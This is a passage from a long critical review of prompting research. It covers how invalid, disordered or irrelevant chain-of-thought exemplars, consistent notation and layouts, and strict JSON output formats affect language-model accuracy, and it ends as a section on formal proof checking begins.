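Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, damaged each of these separately. They started with lightly edited versions of the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had used for GSM8K. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left.

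Wang and colleagues divide a solution into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the intermediate items a solver needs to reach the answer, which are numbers and equations in arithmetic and names in factual questions. Templates are the words around them, such as "So in total they had". Either component can lack relevance, meaning it doesn't come from the question, or coherence, meaning its parts are in the wrong order. This gives four damaged versions of an example, and two more have the same flaw in both components. Another version is relevant and in the right order but contains bad reasoning.

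The table shortens each version of Leah's solution. The accuracy figures are for text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems, with all eight exemplars damaged in the same way. The last column gives the share of the improvement over bare answers that remained despite the damage.

| Version | Leah's solution, shortened | Accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 39 | 15.4% | 0% |
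| Valid | Leah had 32 and her sister 42, so together 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, which left 74 − 35 = 39. | 48.5% | 100% |
| Invalid reasoning | Leah had 32 and her sister 42, so the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, which left 45 − 6 = 39. | 39.5% | 73% |
| Numbers out of order | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32, so together 74 − 35 = 39. They ate 35, which left 42. | 35.8% | 62% |
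| Irrelevant words | Patricia will donate 32 inches of hair and wants to keep 42, so she needs 32 + 42 = 74. She has 35, so she must grow 74 − 35 = 39. | 32.8% | 53% |
| Irrelevant numbers | Leah had 19 and her sister 31, so together 19 + 31 = 50. They ate 29, which left 50 − 29 = 21. | 27.5% | 37% |
| Words out of order | They ate 32, which left 42. At first Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35, so together 74 − 35 = 39. | 25.8% | 31% |
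| Both out of order | They ate 32 + 42 = 74, which left 32. At first Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35, so together 42. | 23.1% | 23% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia will donate 19 inches of hair and wants to keep 31, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so she must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 11.0% | None (4.4 points below bare answers) |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid exemplars achieve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones. For accuracy on GSM8K, the figure is 39.5 / 48.5, or 81%. But the model already scores 15.4% with no working in its prompt, so it makes more sense to ask how much of the gain is left:

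$$\frac{39.5 - 15.4}{48.5 - 15.4} = \frac{24.1}{33.1} \approx 0.73$$

Bad logic therefore cost more than a quarter of what the worked solutions had added.

Results on individual problems also favor the valid prompt. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, the valid one 134 times and the invalid one 62 times. Wang and colleagues cite the 62 as evidence that valid exemplars are not strongly connected to good output. But if validity made no difference, the split should be close to even, and chance alone would produce one this lopsided less than once in a million times. However, there was only one invalid set, so some other property of its eight solutions might have lowered accuracy.

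The invalid solutions also contain much that is correct. Every equation in them is true. In one, 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39, but these operations don't answer the question, and the 6 has no basis in the problem. The solutions still carry results forward from one sentence to the next, and seven of the eight end on the correct answer. So the experiment tests the effect of badly chosen steps but not of false arithmetic.

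The model's solutions are more revealing than its scores because they show that it copied disorder and irrelevance from the exemplars but not bad logic. After invalid exemplars, its correct answers almost always came with sound steps, and its wrong answers contained the same kinds of mistakes as before. After exemplars with the words out of order, 14 of the 20 solutions that Wang and colleagues inspected were also out of order. After exemplars with irrelevant words and numbers, 15 of 20 solutions had little to do with the question, and many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. One likely reason is that the disorder looks much the same in all eight exemplars, whereas the invalid solutions go wrong in eight different ways, leaving no single wrong rule to copy.

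This is good evidence for premise 2, since order and relevance are part of the shape of reasoning, and the model picked them up from the examples. It is poor evidence for the stronger claim about validity. The second solution about Patricia's hair is sound if the question is about her hair. Under questions about other things, solutions like it scored lower than giving no working, and less than a third as high as invalid reasoning about the right subject.

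Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining facts. One exemplar asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a king of Gorkha. The valid solution goes from Dambar Shah to his son and then to his son's child. The invalid one goes from Dambar Shah to his kingdom, then to its founder, then to a child of the founder, but ends with the same name. The score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, was 20.6 with exemplars that gave only answers, 45.2 with valid solutions and 39.4 with invalid ones. Invalid solutions therefore again produced about three quarters of the gain. When the exemplars contained nothing relevant, the score was 23.9.

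The effect of damaged exemplars depends on what the model has already learned. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003, a later version of text-davinci-002, scored 51.5% with invalid exemplars and 54.5% with valid ones, so invalid exemplars kept 92% of the gain. Exemplars with nothing relevant in them were still nearly useless, at 16.2%. The effects on PaLM were much like those on text-davinci-002. But Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on this kind of worked arithmetic, scored 63.8% with valid exemplars and between 63.9% and 65.8% with every damaged version. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports similarly small effects of noisy exemplars on most of the Qwen2.5 models it covers.

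How much the wording matters also depends on the task. In word problems, it provided a good part of the benefit, but *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) describes a task in which most of it was superfluous. Models had to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. Each exemplar gave a request in ordinary English, then a numbered list of its requirements, then the formula. A program deleted pieces of the exemplars for as long as the models' formulas stayed the same. Across six open models, it removed 65% of the characters on average, deleting most of the prose and keeping most of the labels, lists and formulas. This makes sense, because the output consists of labels, lists and formulas, and those parts of the exemplars show the model what to write. However, the program checked the output on only two pairs of requests, and a shortened exemplar might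 fail on others.

### Bad logic on harder tasks

Critics of these findings objected that the tests were few and fairly easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. For each task they wrote three exemplars that reach the correct answer by invalid reasoning. In one, "not (not not True)" is evaluated by reducing "not not True" to "not True", on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. In another, today's date is given as 12 November 2018 because tomorrow is 12 November 2019.

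Averaged over all the tasks, valid exemplars did best, invalid ones did nearly as well, and both beat exemplars that gave only answers. The ranking varied a lot on individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex. They describe the reasoning in their invalid prompts as "completely illogical", which is too strong, because the exemplar about negatives begins with a correct reminder that brackets come first and that "not" comes before "and" and "or". A model could get useful guidance from that reminder and ignore what follows.

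They also found by accident that the supposedly valid exemplars an earlier team had published for at least three of these tasks contained mistakes. In one, −41 turns into −61 halfway through, and the solution then multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123. That is the right answer to the original problem, but −61 × −3 is 183. The earlier team confirmed the errors. Researchers had used these prompts to measure the benefits of step-by-step reasoning, and had found benefits despite the mistakes.

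Invalid reasoning can even help if the prompt marks it as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers and equations in the correct ones. In one exemplar, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The correct explanation goes from 6 pages to 12 a week to 624 a year, while the wrong one starts with 624 pages a week for each friend. On 500 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 69.2% with ordinary worked exemplars to 79.0% with contrastive ones. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised these figures to 71.0% and 86.2%.

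Chia and colleagues argue that contrastive exemplars help because they show a model which faults to avoid, which ordinary exemplars don't do. Their preliminary results make this doubtful. They tried five kinds of wrong explanation from Wang and colleagues' list, and all of them helped. Prompts with invalid reasoning scored 76.0%, and those with disordered or irrelevant explanations scored between 78.8% and 80.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo was unlikely to answer a question about chocolates with a solution about a stranger's hair, yet an explanation of that kind helped more than invalid reasoning, which is a mistake that models do make. The contrastive prompts also contained twice as many explanations as the ordinary ones. A prompt with two correct explanations for each problem would have shown whether the extra text was enough to produce the improvement.

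### Keeping to the template

If valid exemplars aren't essential, the benefit might come from the template they share. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Findings of ACL 2026). They used six open models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion weights, and nine datasets. Three datasets test arithmetic, four test common sense, and two are symbolic puzzles, such as tracking whether a coin is still heads up. Each prompt had four exemplars. Written working made a large difference to these models. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights went from 17.7% to 77.7% on GSM8K and from 45.8% to 100% on the coin puzzle.

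They first compared the words in the models' solutions with the words in the prompt. Words for sequence and operations, such as "then" and "add", matched the exemplars more often than the question. In arithmetic, the numbers matched the question more often. We would expect this from premise 2, with the frame coming from the exemplars and the contents from the new problem.

Next they defined an "imitation count", which is meant to capture how many of a model's outputs follow the structure of a worked solution. For arithmetic, the test has three parts:

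1. The input supplies numbers to work with.
2. The output contains at least one number that was not in the input, which serves as a sign of an intermediate step.
3. The output ends with the phrase "the answer is" and an answer.

None of this checks whether each step follows from the one before. For the chair problem from earlier, "30 + 12 = 42. The answer is 42" would fully pass, even though the shop has 38 chairs.

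Yang, Zhao and colleagues ran five of the models on GSM8K with its own prompt and with prompts borrowed from other datasets. Across prompts, the correlations between imitation count and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. They conclude that chain of thought works mainly by leading the model to a coherent structure, rather than through the logical correctness of individual steps.

The correlations can't support that much. Each data point is a prompt, and the correlation of 0.75 was not statistically significant, which under the usual test is possible only with seven prompts or fewer. Yang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the model's smaller capacity, but the number of prompts is a simpler explanation. With seven prompts, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0 to 0.96.

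The borrowed prompts also differ from GSM8K's own in much more than structure. The sports prompt asks whether sentences about athletes are plausible. It contains no arithmetic, and every solution ends in yes or no. If a model then does badly on word problems, the cause could be the subject, the lack of calculations or the type of answer. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same first author, found that some borrowed prompts performed nearly as well as GSM8K's own. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result on irrelevance, because a borrowed exemplar still answers its own question, whereas the solution about Patricia's hair appears under a question about chocolates.

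Part of the correlation may come from how the experiment measured success. Each output was limited to 300 tokens, and a program searched it for the answer. If a model reached the limit before writing "the answer is", the output failed the imitation test, and the program probably marked it wrong too. These cut-off outputs alone would make the two measures rise and fall together.

Testing whether structure raises accuracy requires changing the structure while keeping everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues came closer to doing this. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points when they put the words in the wrong order, compared with 9 points when they used bad logic. Their experiment, unlike the correlations, makes a reasonable case that structure matters more than validity, at least for text-davinci-002.

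Yang, Zhao and colleagues also measured how certain the models were of their final answers. They did this for three of the four datasets that have a fixed list of possible answers, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$. For a yes-or-no question, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Entropy was much lower with chain of thought than with bare answers, and lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The models also gave higher probabilities to the closing phrase "answer is". Yang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that worked examples narrow the range of possible continuations.

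That may well be right, but a narrower choice is not necessarily a better one. Once a model has written that the coin ends up tails, "no" is almost the only possible answer to whether it is still heads up, even if the model miscounted the flips. Low entropy therefore shows only that the answer follows closely from the text before it, which may be wrong. Yang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their observations suggest a mechanism but don't prove one.

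### Do exemplars teach or select?

Exemplars might teach a model a new way to reason, or they might select one of the many ways of writing that it learned in training, in which case it could already do the reasoning. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that the model acquired most of its ability in pretraining and that the exemplars mainly specify an output format. Several of the results above are consistent with both explanations, including the basic gain from worked exemplars, the template correlations and the fall in entropy.

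Faulty exemplars are a better test of whether a model learns a method from the exemplars or uses them to select a kind of solution it learned in training. If it learns the method, the faults should reappear in its output, whereas a model that is only selecting should write the kind of solution it already knows, even when the exemplars are faulty. The results from the chocolates example with invalid reasoning and Flan-PaLM's steady scores both favour selection.

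Another test is to give a model worked exemplars for material absent from its training data. This is hard to arrange because ordinary training data contains a bit of everything. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model with 5 billion weights only on text suitable for American elementary schools, up to Grade 5. They then put three handwritten worked solutions in the prompt for each type of maths problem. The model's answers became more like the exemplars, for instance by getting shorter. Accuracy rose modestly on elementary problems but not on problems from higher grades. One would expect this result if exemplars only select from what a model has already learned. Li and colleagues note that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones.

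There is also good evidence that worked examples can teach. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) prompted Codex to add long numbers digit by digit. They point out that an ordinary worked sum can fit more than one rule for carrying. In 182 + 376, for example, 2 + 6 carries nothing and 8 + 7 carries 1, which fits both "carry when the sum is more than 9" and "carry when exactly one of the digits is odd". Their examples therefore spelled out every operation, including the reason for each carry. Three such examples, with answers of up to five digits, were enough for almost perfect accuracy on sums with answers of up to 19 digits.

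Zhou and colleagues then put wrong digits into the calculations. Accuracy fell a little when a minority of the steps contained an error, and fell to nearly zero when every step did. Codex followed the procedure in the prompt, errors included. If the exemplars had merely identified the task as addition, it could have ignored the errors, because it had seen plenty of correct addition in training. Whenever its final answer was right, all its intermediate steps were right too.

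A fault that recurs in every step has an effect that scattered faults don't, which may be why Wang and colleagues' eight assorted errors did relatively little harm. The number of examples also matters. Yang, Yang and colleagues swapped the operators in worked solutions, so that a line like 9 − 4 = 5 would become 9 + 4 = 5, but left the final answers correct. This had little effect on GSM8K accuracy with four or five examples in the prompt, but halved it with 40. Faulty evidence does add up, as in the Bayesian calculation in the previous section, but a handful of examples may be too few to show the effect.

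On the coin puzzle, the same faults in the working did little damage to accuracy, even with many exemplars. False final answers did much more. When the exemplars consistently swapped "yes" and "no", the model began to reverse its own answers, a rule that is easy to pick up when only two answers are possible. Random wrong numbers at the end of word problems follow no such rule, and accuracy on GSM8K fell more gradually.

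The evidence for teaching and the evidence for selection are compatible if exemplars can put a model's existing operations into a new order but can't supply operations that it lacks. Codex could already add two digits, and the prompt gave it a procedure for doing so repeatedly. LittleLearner had not been trained on Grade 8 mathematics, and three solved problems didn't make up for that. Hahn and Goyal's theory similarly implies that a prompt can call for a new combination of operations as long as each one occurred in training. This is only an interpretation, because the two experiments used very different models and tasks.

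If this explanation is right, the validity of the worked examples matters least when the prompt gives a few of them for a familiar kind of problem, because the model's training already makes sound steps likely. It matters most when the prompt spells out an unfamiliar procedure, because the model will follow that procedure even if it is consistently wrong.

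## Consistent notation and layout

Advice to keep a prompt's format consistent can mean at least three things:

- *The same symbol for the same object.* If *n* is the number of chairs in the first line of a solution, it doesn't become the number of boxes in the third.
- *The same layout in every exemplar.* They all use the labels "Problem" and "Solution", for example, and all close with "The answer is".
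- *A match between the exemplars and the output.* If the output should contain working and then a labelled answer, the exemplars contain both.

The evidence for each is different, and a well-known result about format may concern none of them.

### Symbols, patterns and text

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) divided worked examples into three components and altered them one at a time. Symbols are the items a model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are equations, or the fixed structures that serve the same purpose in other tasks. Text is the remaining wording. In one example, Shawn has 5 toys and gets 2 more from each parent. The numbers are symbols, "5 + 4 = 9" is a pattern, and the sentences around it are text.

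The four tasks were solving GSM8K word problems, answering questions that ask for a date, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and sorting single digits without being told to sort. The scores below are percentages for PaLM-62B, a now-obsolete Google model with 62 billion weights.

| Exemplars | Word problems | Dates | Sports | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 31.6 | 71.1 | 46.0 |
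| Ordinary chain of thought | 27.4 | 45.2 | 93.7 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders for symbols | 25.7 | 37.4 | 92.1 (activity only) | 61.8 |
| Unusual symbols | 28.2 | 44.5 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Usual pattern missing | 21.5 | 34.2 | 79.0 | 45.0 |
| Pattern without text | 10.0 | 33.5 | 74.1 | 46.0 |
| Wrong pattern | 24.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 64.8 |
| Yoda's word order in the solution | 23.2 | 30.8 | 68.3 | – |

In word problems, the placeholders were Greek letters, which replaced the numbers in both the exemplars' questions and their solutions. For example, Shawn starts with α toys, gets λ more and ends up with π. The prompt contained no actual arithmetic, but it still kept 90% of the gain from chain of thought, and the difference from the ordinary prompt was not statistically significant. To continue such a prompt with real numbers, a model needs a looser mechanism than the exact token matching of an induction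 head.

Deleting the symbols altogether, by contrast, lowered accuracy to 12.0% on word problems and 30.0% on dates, about the same as with examples that gave only answers. A letter at least marks where a quantity belongs and where it appears again.

Giving exemplars the same kind of numbers as the question did not help either. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put decimals in the exemplars and compared this prompt with the ordinary one on the 124 test problems that contain decimals. Only the ordinary prompt led to the right answer on 18 of these problems, and only the decimal prompt did on 6.

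Results on the other tasks are more mixed. In the sports task, replacing the activity with the word "ACTIVITY" did little harm, while replacing the athlete with "PERSON" lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Replacing both left accuracy at 53.0%, barely above chance. Invented names and activities also lowered accuracy, presumably because the model needs to recall which sport an athlete plays, and an activity such as juggling paper cups doesn't belong to any sport. Dates in the year 3069 did no harm, even though one exemplar gave the day after 30 April as 31 April.

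The sorting results are too noisy to support any conclusion. Two-digit numbers seemed to help a lot, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that these numbers made the task easier to recognise, but the three runs behind that result ranged from 66% to 91%. The paper also gives two scores for the prompt without the usual pattern, 45.0% in the main text and 79.3% in the appendix.

Leaving the equations out of the exemplars lowered accuracy on word problems by 6 points, and leaving out the text removed all the benefit of chain of thought. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that text and patterns (here, equations) work together, with text bringing in common knowledge, such as how many legs a dog has, and patterns organising it. Wrong equations did little harm, which agrees with the experiments on invalid exemplars in the previous section, but wrong facts in the sports exemplars pushed accuracy below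 chance.

### The same name for the same thing

The prompt with Greek letters changed the notation but kept it consistent, because α in the question was still α in the solution. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also used some prompts in which the question and solution didn't match in this way, but they didn't present these as tests of consistent notation.

The placeholder prompt for dates used the word "DATE" for both today and tomorrow, so one symbol stood for two different objects in the same solution. Accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with less than 2 for the Greek letters. With the same prompt, accuracy fell by about 15 points for Codex and about 19 for GPT-3. But the placeholder also hid the calendar arithmetic, so the ambiguity may not have caused the drops.

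In another prompt, the example question was still about Shawn's toys, but the solution was about Teddy's cookies, with all the numbers unchanged. This lowered accuracy on word problems to 16.6%, leaving only 38% of the gain from chain of thought. The model often copied the mismatch, for example by writing about sweaters when the question was about apples.

The cleanest comparison comes from the sports task. Two prompts used the same kind of solution, in which someone named Adair Foster plays basketball and juggling paper cups is part of the game. Accuracy was 79.7% when the question was also about Foster. It fell to 69.2% when the question named a real athlete, which was slightly worse than with no working. The gap was wider for the largest PaLM model (79.2% versus 54.5%). Codex showed no gap, but its scores varied widely with the order of the exemplars.

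So there is reasonable evidence that a solution should use the same names as its question. Part of the effect probably comes from relevance, since a solution about Teddy doesn't answer a question about Shawn. None of these arithmetic prompts contained what a mathematician would call inconsistent notation, where a letter means one quantity in line 2 and another in line 5.

### One layout or several

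In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on trivial formatting. They varied the capitalization, separators, spacing and option numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, without changing the words. For each task they computed the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst format's.

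With only ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and one task reached 76 points with a Llama 2 model of 13 billion weights. For GPT-3.5, over 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. More examples, larger models and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

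These models are several generations old, so the numbers are only of historical interest. Sclar and colleagues showed that the choice of layout mattered, but every exemplar within a prompt had the same layout, so their results don't show whether mixing layouts does harm.

The way a program reads the model's answer accounts for some of the sensitivity to layout, but clearly not all of it. Sclar and colleagues scored the tasks in two ways. The figures above come from ranking, which checks whether the right answer is the most probable of the permitted ones, so a model can't lose marks for wording its answer badly. The spreads were even larger when they required the output to begin with the exact answer.

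The closest evidence on mixed layouts again comes from the sports task. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh removed the prompt's usual pattern by writing the exemplars' solutions in several different templates. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 79.0%, which eliminated about two thirds of the benefit of chain of thought. It also fell by 10 to 20 points in the three other models they tried.

One of the resulting errors was on a question about whether Robert Woods could have "killed the powerplay". With the ordinary prompt, the model wrote that Woods plays football, that killing a powerplay is part of hockey and not football, and that the answer is no. With the mixed prompt, it stated the same two facts but left out the comparison between the two sports and answered yes.

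The drop with mixed templates is the best support in these experiments for giving every exemplar the same structure, and it fits the earlier finding that models follow a template. But some of the mixed templates themselves left out the comparison. One contained only the statement that the player and the activity both belong to basketball. The drop may come from those templates rather than from the mixture. A fair test would keep the same steps in every exemplar and vary only their appearance.

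### Small changes and current models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variants that make small changes by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering a layout. The prompts contained no exemplars, so this tests how sensitive the models are to the form of the question.

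The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on every one of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

It would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to rewording. Take Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would get through the whole family with probability

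$$0.938^4 \approx 0.774$$

The measured figure was 80.5%. A small error rate will produce a mistake somewhere in 16 attempts, which explains most of the fall. The originals were about as hard as the variants, and across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on only some runs. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which has little to do with notation.

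Some variants did cause errors of their own. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Such cases are probably rarer in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. As far as such different tests can be compared, the strongest models are now much steadier than the ones Sclar and colleagues studied, but a change that looks trivial to a person can still make most of them fail.

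### Exemplars that match the output

Exemplars that contain only answers show a reasoning model a layout that it isn't supposed to use. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this mismatch in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It compared answer-only exemplars with exemplars that also gave a rationale in the layout the model had learned in training.

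Exemplars with rationales usually did better than those without, by up to 8.71 points, but the advantage was typically much smaller. For VL-Rethinker-7B, the difference ranged from −0.3 to 2.2 points across three datasets and up to eight exemplars.

For LLaVA-CoT, the large gain from a matching layout was mostly a smaller decline as exemplars were added. On M³CoT, a set of reasoning questions about images, the model's score fell from 55.3% with one answer-only exemplar to 44.3% with four. With rationales in the matching layout, it fell from 54.6% to 52.3%.

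A rationale adds content as well as layout, so this isn't a pure test of format. But Huang and colleagues also varied the quality of the rationales and found that it made little difference, which suggests that the content didn't matter much.

Scoring also affects how much exemplars appear to help. In Huang and colleagues' tests with older models, a program marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and it rejected one model's correct answer because it had two words instead of one. Exemplars from the same dataset show the model how long an answer should be. Huang and colleagues expect that using a language model as the judge would remove much of the apparent benefit of exemplars, because it would accept more variation in wording.

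*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in text-only models. The grading program looked for the phrase "answer is:". With more exemplars in the prompt, models used that phrase more reliably and their scores rose. Two other ways of extracting answers from the same reasoning did slightly worse. The exemplars had improved the match between the output and the grader.

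### The dispute over strict output formats

Software often needs a model's output in JSON, a notation with named fields that programs can read. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to every token that would break the format.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared enforcing JSON, requesting a format without enforcing it, and letting the model answer freely before a second step converted the answer. The two-stage method scored about the same as free text. Strict formats tended to reduce performance on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, but they could help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a medical diagnosis task when it had to answer in JSON, probably because the format limited the answers it could give.

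Nguyen and colleagues re-examined those experiments and found faults in the prompts. One task offers seven choices, A to G, but two versions of its instructions gave the number of choices as "four". Instructions meant to be the same for every task differed. Some exemplars had nothing to do with the task. For a puzzle about dancers who swap partners, one exemplar was a sentence about distance runners in Ethiopia, with the response "race".

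They also proposed a remedy, which is to let the model reason without constraint until it produces its end marker and then have the program force it to write a JSON answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B without exemplars.

| Task | Free text, search for a phrase | JSON from the start | Free text, second model extracts | Free text, then forced JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
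| Joining last letters of words | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Partner swaps | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

Using JSON from the start was far worse than reasoning first, though for Gemma 2 the loss on GSM8K was under 3 points. The three free-text columns contain identical reasoning, but on partner swaps the score was 1% or 39% depending on how a program obtained the final letter. A difference that large can obscure any effect of format on reasoning.

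An example from the same paper also shows how little these scores reveal about whether the reasoning is valid. The model correctly answers that Bob ends up dancing with Helga, and forced JSON correctly converts this to choice A. But the second step of the working is false. Bob swaps partners with Eve, who is dancing with Sam, so he should get Sam, but the model gives him Lola. The error doesn't change the answer because a later swap with Alice determines Bob's partner anyway.

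Apart from any effect of scoring, both requesting a format and enforcing it can lower a model's accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured these two effects separately. It tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. For the six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it before any enforcement.

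Most of the loss remained even with exemplars and descriptions of the required format. This limits the advice to match exemplars to the output, since a model shown exactly what to write can still reason worse while writing it. Letting the model answer freely and reformat afterwards worked much better, significantly improving accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowering it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer also recovered most of the loss, but with more exceptions.

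Lee and colleagues suggest that length is part of the explanation. Formatted responses were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. They too had the scoring problem, as their first grading program for mathematics missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup and so exaggerated the loss. They replaced it with a model as judge.

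*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports much larger losses, up to 36 points for a Claude Haiku model with JSON. The loss varied with how detailed the format request was. On hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lost 26 points when the prompt contained a detailed specification of 1,774 characters. In a mode that only guarantees valid JSON, it lost 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

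In October 2026, most of the team that had proposed reasoning first defended enforcement itself. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that earlier comparisons changed the prompt and the expected output along with the decoder. They prove that enforcement can't lower accuracy if the reasoning $R$ is already fixed and the format permits the right answer $Y^*$. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to that answer. Then

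$$P_{\text{constrained}}(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives 0.6 to the right answer, 0.2 to a wrong one and 0.2 to something malformed. Removing the malformed option leaves $Z = 0.8$ and raises the right answer to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In experiments with the same prompt and the same expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding across eleven open models.

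The proof is sound but narrow. It counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so part of the gain follows from the definition. It also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge could help or hurt. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on both the reasoning and the answer, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics, often because it filled the answer field with a remark about how to proceed instead of a number.

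These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Asking for a strict format can make a model reason worse, enforcing the format on a finished answer is harmless or useful, and poor grading has exaggerated some of the differences. The problem is also fading in some models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano lost almost nothing on average when the format wasn't enforced.

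Two of the models even did better on logic puzzles when they had to fill in a template. Another model, Nemotron 3 Nano, tended to start its free-text solutions by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. Requiring JSON output made it write out its reasoning first, and its accuracy rose.

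## What demonstrated deduction does for a proof

Premise 3 is that text with the shape of worked reasoning is more often valid. Word problems are an awkward place to test this, because a person has to read each solution and judge every step. In formal logic a program can do the judging, as long as it knows the premises, the permitted rules and the steps the model wrote. Three rules come up repeatedly below:

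- *Modus ponens*: from "if A, then B" and A, conclude B.
- *Proof by cases*: if A or B is true, and C follows from each of them, conclude C.
- *Proof by contradiction*: suppose the opposite of what you want to prove, derive a contradiction, and reject the supposition.

Modus ponens works only with statements that are already established. Proof by cases and proof by contradiction require temporary assumptions, so these proofs are longer and harder to lay out.

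### A fork with two valid exits

Suppose a prompt gives these facts about invented creatures: every glim is a torb, every torb is a velk, every velk is blue, every torb is a posk, every posk is a rund, and Mo is a glim. The task is to prove that Mo is blue.

Modus ponens at first gives only "Mo is a torb", and then two steps are possible. "Mo is a velk" leads to "Mo is blue", while "Mo is a posk" leads to "Mo is a rund", from which nothing more follows. Both steps apply the same rule in the same words, and a checker that looks at one line at a time would accept every line of the path to "rund", even though that path proves nothing about Mo's colour.

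Suppose a prover makes only valid steps and never backtracks, but sometimes has to choose between two steps, only one of which leads to the conclusion. If it chooses at random, it will be right half the time for one such choice and one time in eight for three in a row. To do better, it has to look ahead. Worked examples may not help much with this, because a finished proof shows only the steps taken, not the alternatives or the reasons for rejecting them.

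### How a program reads a written proof

In 2022, a program could already tell a wrong turn from a bad inference. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a dataset called PrOntoQA for this purpose. Its generator makes each question in four stages:

1. It draws a small ontology, which is a hierarchy of three to ten concepts where each is a kind of the next one up ("every cat is a carnivore"). Concepts can also have properties, such as "not herbivorous".
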